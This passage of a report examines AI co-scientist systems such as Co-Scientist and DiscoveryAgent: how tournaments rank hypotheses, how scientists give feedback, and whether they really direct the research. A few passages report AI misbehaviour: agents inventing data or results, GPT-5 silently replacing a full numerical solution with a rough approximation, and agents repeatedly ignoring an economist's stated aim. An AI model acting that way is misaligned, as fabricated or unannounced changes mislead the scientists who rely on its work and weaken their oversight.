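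The reply also depends on the scientist catching what the judge missed. Sometimes this is realistic, as when an oncologist quickly rejects a drug that is too toxic for the patients in question. But Si and colleagues' reviewers were experts too, and they also gave the LLM ideas scores that the experiments did not support. The judge and the scientist may both be convinced by an idea whose flaw only an experiment can reveal. The shortlist could then even waste the scientist's three hours on attractive ideas that don't work.

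### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to run experiments on hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of a tournament without telling the experimenters how the hypotheses ranked. A higher success rate in the top group would indicate that the ranking tracks scientific merit, while equal rates across the groups would support the criticism that the tournament rewards persuasion.

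Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses have not shown whether its rankings track scientific merit, because people chose which hypotheses to test from the top of the list. A high success rate among these could be due to how the system generated ideas, how it ranked them, or which ones people chose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% for high-ranked hypotheses and 10% for low-ranked ones, researchers would need to test about 62 from each group.

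That is a lot of tests for biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each biological test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The number might be manageable for drug repurposing, since a laboratory can run the same simple cell test on many existing drugs. However, an effect on cells in a dish would still be far from a useful treatment.

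Machine learning is an easier place to start, because software can run the experiments. In 2026, Si and colleagues built automated environments that test ideas for training LLMs. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* reports that a search guided by the results could beat the baselines. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results, sometimes made its ideas less varied. Researchers could use the same kind of environment to test a tournament's highest- and lowest-ranked ideas with fairly few resources.

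Citations and reviewers' scores are easier to obtain than results, but they have problems too. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers gather citations. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. The reviewers had seen the complete papers, so they had more information than someone who reads only a proposal. But their scores are still expert opinions, and a sound study can easily show that its hypothesis is false.

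To test the claim about saving time, researchers would need one more comparison. One group of specialists would have three hours to choose what to test from the 30 top-ranked hypotheses, and a second group would have the same time to choose from 30 picked at random from those that passed review. If the first group's choices succeeded more often in the laboratory, the ranking would be worth using even if its order was only roughly right. If both groups did equally well, scientists could skip the tournament and read a random sample.

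## Feedback during a run

A tournament's ranking is only a rough guide to a hypothesis's merit, so a scientist may want to correct the search before seeing the shortlist. Most systems accept some feedback, but they differ in when they accept it and how their agents use it.

### Co-Scientist's four channels

During a Co-Scientist run, a scientist can refine the goal, review a hypothesis, enter their own, or comment by chat. Gottweis and colleagues describe the system as working under continuous oversight from human experts, but the system doesn't enforce it. The published pseudocode never pauses for human input between reading the goal and returning the report, so a scientist who wants to intervene has to remember to check on the run.

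Refining the goal probably has the widest effect, because most of the published prompts include the goal. If a scientist refines it to ask for the earliest cause of ALS, new hypotheses, revisions and matches should all follow the new wording.

It is less clear what happens to ratings that hypotheses earned under the old goal. If the system keeps them, they could take a long time to correct. With $K$ = 32, a hypothesis rated 1400 would drop below 1200 only after losing ten matches in a row to opponents rated 1200. Until then it might stay in the top five, where the Evolution agent would keep building on it. After a major change of goal, it may be better to start a new run and enter any old hypotheses that are still relevant.

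A scientist's manual review has a narrower effect. The system uses it to evaluate and improve the hypothesis, but Gottweis and colleagues describe no rule that gives it more weight than a review by the Reflection agent. Both ranking prompts have one slot for a review of each hypothesis, with no label showing whether a person or an agent wrote it. The Reflection agent may also review the same hypothesis several times, and Gottweis and colleagues don't explain how the system combines those reviews with the scientist's. The judge could therefore give a specialist's decisive objection no more weight than any other comment.

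Reviewers should give reasons as well as scores. The judge in single-turn comparisons has to ignore scores, so a score of 1 out of 5 without reasons may not affect a hypothesis's matches. An objection that appears in only one review may also be left out of the Meta-review agent's summary of recurring criticisms. If the objection applies to many hypotheses, the scientist should probably add it to the goal.

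Scientists can also enter their own hypotheses into the tournament, where the system ranks them alongside its own and can combine the two. Gottweis and colleagues mention no exception to the usual starting rating of 1200, so a scientist's idea seems to get no head start. If it loses its early matches, the system may never develop it. A scientist who has already decided to pursue an idea should put it in the goal instead.

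Some evidence suggests that the system can improve on a person's idea. Gottweis and colleagues had the agents revise the specialists' best guesses on the 15 test goals. The ratings of these hypotheses at first rose about as fast as those of the system's own hypotheses, then rose higher. The system's own judge produced the ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary. They don't report a comparison with runs that started from another LLM's guess, so the benefit may have come from having an extra starting point rather than from the specialists' knowledge.

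Chat is the least documented channel. Scientists can use it to add constraints, give feedback and suggest new directions, but Gottweis and colleagues don't explain how the system processes a message, or whether it gives a person's comment priority over the agents' reviews. Suppose a scientist writes, "Too many of these are about lipids." If the system treats this as a review, a few hypotheses may do worse in their matches. If it adds the comment to the preferences, the whole search may move away from lipids. The scientist can make this broader shift more likely by asking for a change to the goal.

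### Kinds of feedback

In August 2026, Emami and colleagues classified 19 research systems by the main point at which human feedback enters:

- **Finished outputs:** a person sets the question and evaluates the result.
- **Phase boundaries:** a person can comment between stages, such as after the system proposes ideas and before it runs experiments.
- **The plan:** a person helps shape the steps before the system carries them out.
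- **Any moment:** a person can interrupt or redirect the agents while they work.

Feedback during a run can take three forms. Evaluating means judging the quality of an output, guiding means giving instructions, demonstrations or critiques, and correcting means editing the work directly. Feedback is coarse if it gives a single assessment of a whole output, and fine-grained if it targets a particular step.

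The ALS hypothesis about nuclear pores can illustrate all of these types of feedback. A scientist who calls it weak is giving coarse, evaluative feedback. A scientist who advises following the cells over time, to see which change comes first, is giving guidance on one part of the proposal. The hypothesis included a second kind of chemical change that the scientist hadn't asked for, and deleting it would be a fine-grained correction. In practice the types overlap, since a good peer review usually contains both a judgement and a critique.

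The table shows where Emami and colleagues place nine of the systems, including two not yet introduced. Organa, a robotic assistant for chemistry experiments, lets a person criticise its plans before it starts. MAPPS, a system for materials research, requests approval at each step.

| Main point of feedback | System | Type | Detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs | The AI Scientist-v2 | Evaluating | Coarse | After the task |
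| Finished outputs | Kosmos | Evaluating | Coarse | After the task |
| Phase boundaries | Co-Scientist | Evaluating | Coarse | During the task |
| Phase boundaries | Denario | Correcting | Fine | During the task |
| The plan | Organa | Guiding | Fine | Before the task |
| The plan | MAPPS | Guiding | Fine | During the task |
| Any moment | freephdlabor | Correcting | Fine | During the task |
| Any moment | EvoScientist | Correcting | Fine | During the task |
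| Any moment | OmniScientist | Evaluating | Coarse | During the task |

The largest class, with seven of the 19 systems, takes coarse, evaluative feedback on outputs after the task is finished. Emami and colleagues rank feedback at phase boundaries second and say that only a handful of systems allow interruption at any moment, but their table lists four systems in each of the other three classes. They chose a representative set rather than counting every system, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the field.

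OmniScientist's row shows that a person may be able to comment at any time and still have no way to change a particular step.

Co-Scientist's place in the table is debatable. Emami and colleagues describe scientists as steering it between rounds, but its agents work in parallel from a queue of tasks, with no fixed point at which a round ends. A scientist can refine the goal at any time, and can also enter a hypothesis, which goes well beyond evaluation. Still, the table classifies systems by their main feedback channel, and reviewing what the agents have written is arguably what Co-Scientist users mainly do during a run.

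### Editing Denario's files

Denario, an automated scientist system from 2025, works in phases and stores each phase's inputs and outputs in Markdown, a simple text format. A scientist can edit them before the system resumes.

Suppose Denario has planned an analysis of the hospital records from the earlier example, in which an age of 0 may mean that the patient's age is unknown. A scientist who knows this can add a line to the plan that excludes patients with a recorded age of 0, and the agent in the next phase works from the corrected plan. In Co-Scientist, the same point might be one review among many.

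However, the scientist has to read the plan closely enough to spot the problem. Since the natural time to edit is between phases, a faulty analysis may finish before anyone corrects it.

### Interrupting freephdlabor

Scientists can interrupt the agents in freephdlabor, another system from 2025, while they work. According to Emami and colleagues, the system saves the scientist's correction in a persistent memory. The scientist could stop an analysis as soon as the babies with heart attacks appeared and explain what an age of 0 means. Agents that consult the memory later should avoid the same mistake, including in analyses planned after the correction.

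A correction that the system remembers can also cause errors in later work. "Ignore patients with an age of 0" is sensible for the heart-attack analysis but would ruin a later study of newborns by excluding them. Scientists therefore need to state which analyses a correction applies to, and ideally review the system's memory from time to time.

Emami and colleagues credit EvoScientist with a related ability, a memory that learns a user's preferences across sessions. Lyu and colleagues' design doesn't clearly support this claim. It has one memory for research directions and another for useful ways to process data and train models, and neither records a user's preferences. Emami and colleagues may be describing a software feature that isn't part of this design.

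### Choosing DiscoveryAgent's next hypothesis

DiscoveryAgent, which came out after the classification, would probably belong with the systems that take feedback at phase boundaries, since the scientist steps in between rounds. Queen and colleagues call this hypothesis steering. It works as follows:

1. The system saves a report on the round, its accumulated findings, its code and a record of every step.
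2. An agent uses the original task, the accumulated findings and the latest report to propose several hypotheses for the next round. Each comes with a justification and a plan for testing it. The scientist can narrow the choice beforehand by naming a question, mechanism or method to prioritise.
3. The scientist questions the record through a chat interface, for instance to find out why the agents ran an analysis or which evidence supports a claim. Audit agents, which can search the saved steps and code, answer these questions.
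4. The scientist accepts a hypothesis, edits it, asks the agent to revise or regenerate it in response to written comments, or replaces it with their own.
5. The scientist can attach more general guidance, such as a request to avoid causal language or use more detailed data.
6. The system gives the chosen hypothesis and the guidance to a director agent, with an instruction to test that hypothesis. The director then plans and runs the round without further input.

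The scientist's decision has much more influence here than a review has in Co-Scientist. It doesn't depend on winning matches, and the director is instructed to stick to analyses related to the hypothesis and guidance. The scientist also sees results before deciding, while a Co-Scientist user mostly sees untested proposals and other agents' opinions of them.

But the scientist can also send an entire round in a poor direction, and this procedure doesn't require any agent to object. Asking questions first reduces that risk if the scientist knows what to ask, but it takes effort. The computational biologist who used DiscoveryAgent found that its initial hypotheses often needed substantial editing before they posed meaningful biological questions.

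An economist using DiscoveryAgent had to correct it repeatedly because the agents kept trying to establish what had caused changes in insurance costs, when the economist wanted only to describe the changes. The system clears the director's conversation between rounds and carries forward a summary of findings, so advice about method may be lost unless the scientist attaches it again. A memory for corrections, like freephdlabor's, might have reduced the repetition.

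### Whether agents ask for help

Feedback during a task is easiest to give when the agent asks for it at the right time, because otherwise someone has to watch the work and notice when it goes wrong. Emami and colleagues tested how often an agent asks, using GPT-5-mini on ten tasks from AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents. Each task runs from an idea to a finished report.

| Set-up | Questions asked over the ten tasks | Average score |
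|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking a person | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to seek feedback | 1 | 0.36 |
| The same, with an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

When the agent was only encouraged to ask questions, it asked just one. It tended to make assumptions when a task was ambiguous or an important resource was missing. Emami and colleagues also saw agents invent data or results in this experiment. They conclude that the agent doesn't recognize when it should ask.

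When the agent had to ask before every action, 71% of its questions were requests for an evaluation of its work, 25% were requests for guidance, such as which of several options the user preferred, and 4% were requests for a correction. About two-thirds of the questions were coarse.

No human gave feedback in this experiment. Every question the agent asked got the same kind of automatic reply, which only prompted it to continue. A person who stopped before every action and got no useful reply would probably do worse too. The falling scores therefore don't show that human feedback does harm. The experiment tests whether and how the agent asks, not the value of a good answer.

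The drop from 0.39 to 0.36 may well be noise, since it involves ten tasks and a single question. The drop to 0.24 is large enough to suggest that constant asking hurts performance, perhaps because it distracts the agent or uses up steps. To measure the benefit of asking, researchers would need to run the same tasks with informed answers. Emami and colleagues suggest doing this cheaply by having a stronger LLM play the scientist.

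GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, and current models may be better at choosing when to ask. But Emami and colleagues still considered the problem open for frontier models in August 2026, citing research from earlier that year.

### Many small interventions or a few large ones

Emami and colleagues offer a simple formula for when a person's involvement is worthwhile:

$$U(H,A) = CA(H,A) - CD(H,A)$$

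Here $H$ stands for the humans in a team and $A$ for its agents. $U$ is the overall value of working together. $CA$, the collaboration advantage, is how much better the team performs than its best member would alone. $CD$, the collaboration disadvantage, is the burden of communicating and coordinating, including the mental effort. The formula doesn't give actual values, but it shows that a helpful comment can still add more burden than benefit.

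DiscoveryAgent's economics project ran for seven rounds and 160 queries, where a query is one task that the director gives to another agent. The economist therefore had six chances to choose a hypothesis between rounds. The table compares this with a system that needs approval for every query. The times are invented and assume that the system waits an average of 20 minutes for the scientist to notice each request.

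| | Approve every query | Choose a hypothesis between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 160 | 6 |
| Scientist's time per decision | 2 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Scientist's total time | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Time the system waits for the scientist to notice | 53 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours |

The scientist spends a similar amount of time either way, but with 160 approvals the project stalls for more than two days and the scientist can't concentrate on much else. People who have to approve that many requests also tend to stop reading them. The astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent said the agents' autonomy between rounds reduced this "approval fatigue" and left time to interpret failures and consult colleagues. That is one user's account, published by the system's developers, but it is plausible.

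Large interventions also give scientists more control over a project's direction. Someone who approves queries one at a time can reject a faulty analysis but may never consider whether the project addresses the right question. Queen and colleagues call their approach "low-frequency, high-leverage" because the scientist steps in when the objective is about to change.

The main weakness of rare interventions is that errors have time to spread. If a mistake is equally likely at any point in a 25-query round, an average of 12 more queries will run before the scientist can correct it. DiscoveryAgent can return to an earlier saved state, which limits the damage, but only if somebody finds the mistake. In the genomics project, the agents grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as relatives. This made no biological sense and undermined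 the round's conclusion. The scientist had chosen a new hypothesis after every round, but the mistake was not discovered until a later audit.

A scientist who sees only a summary at the end of a round can easily miss some mistakes. Emami and colleagues describe a physicist who used GPT-5 to model how burning spreads through nuclear fusion fuel. GPT-5 sometimes replaced a full numerical solution with a rough approximation without mentioning it, and the physicist had to notice and reject the change.

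The best frequency therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it. Computer analyses are usually easy to repeat, so it makes sense to let them run and save the scientist's attention for the next hypothesis. If a robot is about to use the last sample of a patient's cells, a person should approve that step even if they have already approved the plan. When software can check results automatically, as in the loops that improve a score, Emami and colleagues expect the drawbacks of involving a person to outweigh the benefits.

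In Co-Scientist, a wrong hypothesis does little harm by itself, but the Evolution agent may build on it for the rest of the run. A scientist who has time to intervene only once should probably do so early, when there are just enough hypotheses to show whether the system has misinterpreted the goal. Correcting the goal then could prevent dozens of irrelevant revisions, while a correction near the end would mostly help the next run.

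## What counts as steering

A system can accept plenty of feedback without changing course, so counting the places where a scientist can comment is a poor way to measure control. It helps to separate three things:

- **Input** is anything a person gives the system, such as a goal, a review or an edit.
- **Influence** is a person's effect on what the system pursues. Someone has influence if the system pursues different questions or hypotheses because of something they did.
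- **Authority** is the power to decide. Someone has authority over a choice if the system has to follow their decision.

A design can offer input, influence or authority without the others. The ratings of seed ideas in The AI Scientist's template were input but had no apparent influence. The experts whose comparisons shaped Robin's judge influence every later run that reuses its prompt, although they have no input into those runs or authority over them. A DiscoveryAgent user has authority over the next hypothesis, but if she accepts every suggestion unchanged, she has little influence on the research.

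Steering is influence in the direction the person intended. A scientist can steer without authority, for instance by writing a review that happens to sway the tournament, but she can't count on having that influence.

### Two tests for steering

The first test is whether a different instruction would have changed what the system pursued. The direct way to check is to run the same goal with two different instructions, several times each, because an LLM's output varies even when the prompt stays the same. The instruction matters only if results differ more between the two instructions than between repeat runs of the same one.

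In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models a topic in machine learning and a set of eight papers, generated several ideas from each set, and compared them with ideas generated from the topic alone. Ideas from the same set were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But ideas pooled from different sets were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied than that baseline for four of the five methods of choosing papers. So a scientist who attaches different papers can expect different ideas.

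The second test is whether the person knew enough to intend the change. In the same study, the paper that came first in the prompt accounted for about 22% to 35% of the measured influence on an idea, even when the researchers shuffled the papers. An equal share would be 12.5%. A scientist who lists her papers alphabetically by author may therefore unintentionally push the search towards an author whose name begins with A, which doesn't count as steering. It would count if she knew about the effect and put the most important paper first.

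A scientist can intend a change without predicting the exact hypothesis. If she could predict it, she wouldn't need the system. But she needs a fair idea of what kind of change to expect, and whoever wrote the ALS goal may not have had one when using the word "causes".

### The argument that the scientist stays in charge

The case for saying that the scientist directs a co-scientist system has three premises:

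1. The scientist sets the goal.
2. The goal largely determines what the system explores.
3. The scientist makes an informed final choice.

Therefore, the scientist directs the research.

The premise that the scientist sets the goal is hard to dispute for most systems. AutoDiscovery is an exception because it can start from a dataset without a research question. The other two premises are less certain.

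### How much the goal determines

The goal usually determines the subject but leaves open many choices about which answers to pursue. Developers fill some of the gaps with default criteria. If a scientist doesn't mention risk, for example, she gets the developers' balance between novelty and plausibility. The system fills other gaps by inferring preferences, as when Co-Scientist applied "feasible" to the whole ALS hypothesis instead of only the experiment.

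The goal also may not override the underlying model's tendencies, such as producing similar ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five LLMs and five set-ups, one of which was their own version of Co-Scientist's tournament. Each run started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for novel ideas. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the AI ideas overall, 0.563 for those from the tournament, and 0.599 for papers written by people.

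Small model size doesn't seem to explain the result. Four of the five models were small, but the larger one, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the agents, because the human papers came from many groups with different equipment, data and funding, while the agents had only a few papers and a standard prompt. A detailed goal from a real scientist might have made the agents' ideas more varied.

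Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. They see this as a weakness, but it is partly a strength in a co-scientist system, because the scientist has supplied the question and presumably wants an answer to it. Ideas that stay close to their starting material are evidence that the material matters, which supports the second premise.

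Repetition is harder to defend. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024), the system generated 4,000 ideas for a topic, and all but 200 were near-duplicates of earlier ones. Asking for more ideas mostly produced repeats, and a scientist reading the list couldn't tell which directions the system had never reached.

LLMs may rarely propose some kinds of hypothesis. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent papers. The papers' human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, such as "this gene has no effect on the disease", and every model proposed them even less often. A scientist who knows this can ask for null hypotheses in her goal; otherwise, she may never notice that they are missing.

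These habits may weaken, because they depend on the model and the system's design. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range of ideas than ordinary chat models. Wang and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more varied ideas on average than their 2025 predecessors when they had no papers to work from. *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) raised a measure of diversity from 0.24 to 0.55 with an evolutionary search that combines and mutates ideas.

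### Narrowing across science

A scientist can get a good shortlist while science as a whole becomes less varied. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that separate LLM sessions tend to give less diverse ideas than separate people do. If a hundred laboratories give the same system similar goals, each may receive ideas that seem new to it but have also gone to many of the others. Ding and colleagues point out that scoring ideas one at a time can't reveal this overlap, because it is a property of the whole collection. Gottweis and colleagues list more uniform research directions among the risks of systems like theirs.

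The best-known evidence on science as a whole is about AI in general. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*. They used a language model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measured how much of that space samples of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than samples of papers that didn't.

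This finding is weak evidence about whether a Co-Scientist user's goal determines what the system explores. Most of the data come from the decades before LLMs, when scientists used AI mainly to analyse data. Hao and colleagues suggest that researchers who use AI gather around topics with plenty of data, though they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect. If they are right, the scientists were choosing narrower topics themselves, without an agent proposing hypotheses.

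AI can also move research in the opposite direction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study, but scientists still decided what to ask about them.

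The second premise therefore holds better for the research subject than for the approach. A scientist who asks about nuclear pores and ALS will mostly get hypotheses about nuclear pores and ALS. But unless her goal is detailed enough to narrow the options, the specific hypotheses depend heavily on the model, the developers' criteria and the papers the model reads.

### Choosing five hypotheses from 400

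The third premise is that the scientist makes an informed final choice. Suppose a system generates 400 hypotheses and shows the top 30 to a scientist, who chooses five to test. The 30 and the five match Google's leukaemia study, but the 400 is invented. Her favourite is the hypothesis she would like best if she read all 400.

If the system's ranking is unrelated to hers, the chance that her favourite is on the shortlist is 30/400, or 7.5%. The best of the 30 hypotheses on the shortlist would be about 13th in her own ranking, on average. She would probably be satisfied with it, and would have no way of knowing about the 12 or so she would have preferred.

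The more the two rankings agree, the better she does. The table assumes that her scores and the system's scores both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is the one in the first column. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the scores match perfectly.

| Correlation between the scores | Chance that her favourite is shown | Average number of her top five shown |
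|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 34% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 4.7 |

The figure of 0.35 comes from Bao and colleagues, who asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people. Three LLM judges rated hypotheses on the same scales, and no judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or the probability of being true. At a correlation of 0.35, the shortlist would omit the scientist's favourite about two times in three.

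A real tournament could do better or worse than this, because the judges in the study were older models that scored hypotheses individually, and the correlation covers hypotheses for many different papers instead of 400 answers to one goal. The correlation is still a more realistic starting point than assuming perfect agreement or none.

Developers can also raise the agreement by training a model on scientists' ratings, as Bao and colleagues did with a small model. In 67% of biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated as more probable. Under the table's assumptions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, at which the scientist's favourite would make the shortlist roughly half the time.

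A longer list also helps. With a correlation of 0.35, showing her 100 hypotheses instead of 30 would raise the chance of including her favourite from 34% to about 65%. Showing her all 400 would guarantee it, but reading them at six minutes each would take 40 hours. Reading summaries first is a reasonable compromise. Co-Scientist already writes a short summary of each hypothesis and assigns it a category. At 20 seconds per summary, she could scan the whole list in a little over two hours, then read the most promising hypotheses in full.

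Even the full list contains only hypotheses the system generated. If it never generated a null hypothesis, the scientist won't find one by reading further down the list.

### Knowing enough to choose

An informed choice also requires knowing whether the claims behind each option are sound. This matters especially in DiscoveryAgent, where the scientist chooses the next hypothesis based partly on the system's own analyses. Queen and colleagues tested whether the system's audit agents help people spot errors. They planted errors in a paper about one of the system's projects and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the saved research record and an audit agent to question, and found an average of 3.5 each.

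The difference is large, but the group was very small and the developers were testing their own system. The result suggests that scientists need more than the final report and the code to make an informed choice, even though they could in principle check everything. However, the reviewers were looking for errors, and Queen and colleagues didn't measure whether the audit agents helped anyone choose a better hypothesis.

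### Laboratory heads and other replies

A defender of the argument can reply that this objection sets too high a standard. The head of a laboratory also chooses from ideas that others bring. Students and postdoctoral researchers read the literature, discard ideas they think are weak and present a few favourites. The head never hears about the rest, yet most people would agree that she directs the laboratory's research.

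This is a strong argument that choosing from a shortlist can amount to directing, but laboratory heads do more than choose. Hao and colleagues examined scientists' own statements of their contributions to papers. Junior scientists did mostly technical work, such as running experiments. Their share of conceptual work, such as conceiving ideas and writing, rose during their careers and reached 60% or more by the time they led projects. A typical head therefore seems to play a large part in producing ideas as well as selecting them.

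A laboratory head also picks the people in her group, and can learn over the years that one student is too cautious and another dislikes statistics. If they have different blind spots, one may bring her an idea that another has discarded. Agents that all run on the same model are less likely to correct each other in this way. A Co-Scientist user is in a fairly similar position to a laboratory head if she adds her own hypotheses, learns the system's habits and reads beyond the top of the list, but not if she just enters a sentence and picks from 30 results.

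Scientists who dislike the default criteria can edit them, which gives them real influence. But editing passes the intention test only if they know what the defaults are and what a change would do. Few users are likely to know about the fixed list of criteria in the debate prompt, for example.

The most persuasive reply is that a wider search can find hypotheses nobody would otherwise have considered. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes this argument about problems with an enormous number of possible answers, such as theories of gravity or combinations of genes. Human intuition leads researchers to promising areas but leaves most possibilities unexplored.

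In the example of 400 hypotheses, suppose the scientist could think of only five on her own, and they were typical of the 400. On average, the best of them would be about 67th in her ranking, while the best on even a shortlist unrelated to her preferences would be 13th. With the shortlist, she would have less control over which hypotheses she considered, but would end up with one she liked better.

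A scientist's preferences also narrow the search. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. A system that matched a scientist's taste perfectly might just return what she would have thought of anyway. This is a good reason to want a system that sometimes disagrees with her, but it doesn't show that she directs the research, since she can benefit from options she had no part in choosing.

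### What the builders want

In *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025), Google presented Co-Scientist as a collaborative tool for experts, not a way to automate science. Gottweis and colleagues call their approach "scientist-in-the-loop", but they expect that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories could eventually create an autonomous system that generates and tests hypotheses and learns from the results. Google therefore seems to treat the scientist's role as a feature of the current product more than a permanent principle.

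Queen and colleagues give more weight to the scientist's authority. They think agents should carry out well-defined analyses while experts decide what is worth investigating, and they warn that a system that sidelines the experts' judgement could produce more research without better science. In this report's terms, they want the scientist to have authority and to pass the intention test.

Emami and colleagues want researchers to study scientists and agents as a team, instead of measuring only what the agents can do alone. They want people to have more chances to intervene between setting the goal and checking the result, as long as the benefit outweighs the burden. They acknowledge that the experiments needed to measure this are expensive.

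Other builders want to reduce the scientist's involvement. Emami and colleagues cite a series of position papers that predict AI scientists will rely less and less on human judgement. Sakana AI subtitled its first paper on The AI Scientist "Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery", but *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that current systems still operate under human supervision.

AI companies also increasingly present their systems as making discoveries themselves, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that 950 of its Claude agents had found a previously undescribed repeating pattern in DNA around a known enzyme after working for 21 hours. In the company's laboratory, agents read the literature and form hypotheses, which human scientists then test. Some biologists objected, and one argued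 in a widely shared post that finding such patterns is often the easy part.

Supporters of full autonomy could accept every criticism of the three-premise argument and still say that, if an experiment confirms a hypothesis, the result is the same whether or not a scientist steered the system towards it. Queen and colleagues would reply that an experiment can show whether an answer is right, but someone still has to decide whether the question was worth asking.

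## What people decided in the published discoveries

In nearly all the published discoveries, people chose the research question, and they usually also chose which of the system's proposals to test. The cases differ in how narrow the question was and how much the scientists already knew about the answer.

### Leukaemia drugs

In Co-Scientist's best-documented study, the researchers chose the disease, acute myeloid leukaemia, and decided to look for existing drugs that might treat it. Co-Scientist ranked the candidates, and expert oncologists picked five from the top 30. Gottweis and colleagues explain that the oncologists favoured drugs likely to act on several processes at once, such as inflammation, altered metabolism and uncontrolled growth.

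Three of the five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes: binimetinib, a melanoma drug; pacritinib, a drug for a bone-marrow disease; and cerivastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in every leukaemia cell line except NOMO-1. It took a much higher dose to have the same effect on TK6, a control line of blood cells without leukaemia.

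The binimetinib result is less of a discovery than it may seem, because doctors had already tried the drug against this leukaemia in a phase II trial, where it did little for heavily treated patients with mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the researchers later supplied their clinical framework, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments. These groups are nearly opposite, and the second resembles the patients in the earlier trial. Someone with medical knowledge has to notice this and decide which suggestion to follow.

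Cerivastatin's maker withdrew it from sale in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage in some patients, so the drug lacks the good safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

It is also hard to tell how much the oncologists' choices helped, because the researchers tested five of the 30 candidates and had no comparison group. Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so a haematologist who picked five from memory might also have had three successes.

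The researchers then gave Co-Scientist a harder task, ranking drugs that nobody had repurposed for this leukaemia and that had no preclinical evidence behind them. This time it received no expert feedback and no scores from DepMap, a public database that shows which genes cancer cells need to survive. Gottweis and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the system could propose drugs without oversight. But experts still reviewed the list and chose three drugs for laboratory testing: nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6.

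Only KIRA6 worked, and it worked very unevenly. A lower IC50 means that a smaller dose is enough.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM | 18 times lower |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM | 1.25 times lower |
| TK6 | Control | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM | 4.8 times higher |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times higher |

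Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference for KG-1a and suggest that KIRA6 may be most useful against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, which is a reasonable idea to test next. However, two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells, and one of them was MOLM-13, the line the scientists had singled out in their research goal. KIRA6 therefore failed to meet the original goal, which was to find a drug that stops MOLM-13 cells and does little harm to healthy ones.

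The choice of cell line may also have affected the count of one success in three. The result Gottweis and colleagues give for nanvuranlat and leflunomide is little effect on MOLM-13. KIRA6 would also have looked poor if the researchers had tested it only on that cell line. They chose the cell lines using both Co-Scientist's reasoning and a clinical expert's.

### Drug combinations and the four hours

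The researchers also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. Drugs are synergistic if they do more together than their separate effects would lead one to expect, but there are several ways to define the expected effect. The highest-single-agent model expects a combination only to match its better drug. The Bliss model treats the drugs as acting independently. If drug A alone inhibits a fraction $E_A$ of cell growth and drug B a fraction $E_B$, the model expects the pair to inhibit:

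$$E_{AB} = E_A + E_B - E_A E_B$$

If drug A inhibits 40% and drug B inhibits 30%, the first model predicts 40% inhibition for the pair and the Bliss model predicts 58%. A pair that inhibits 50% therefore counts as synergistic under the first model but antagonistic (the drugs interfere with each other) under the Bliss model. Gottweis and colleagues used both models for a three-drug combination and a third method, the combination index, for a two-drug combination.

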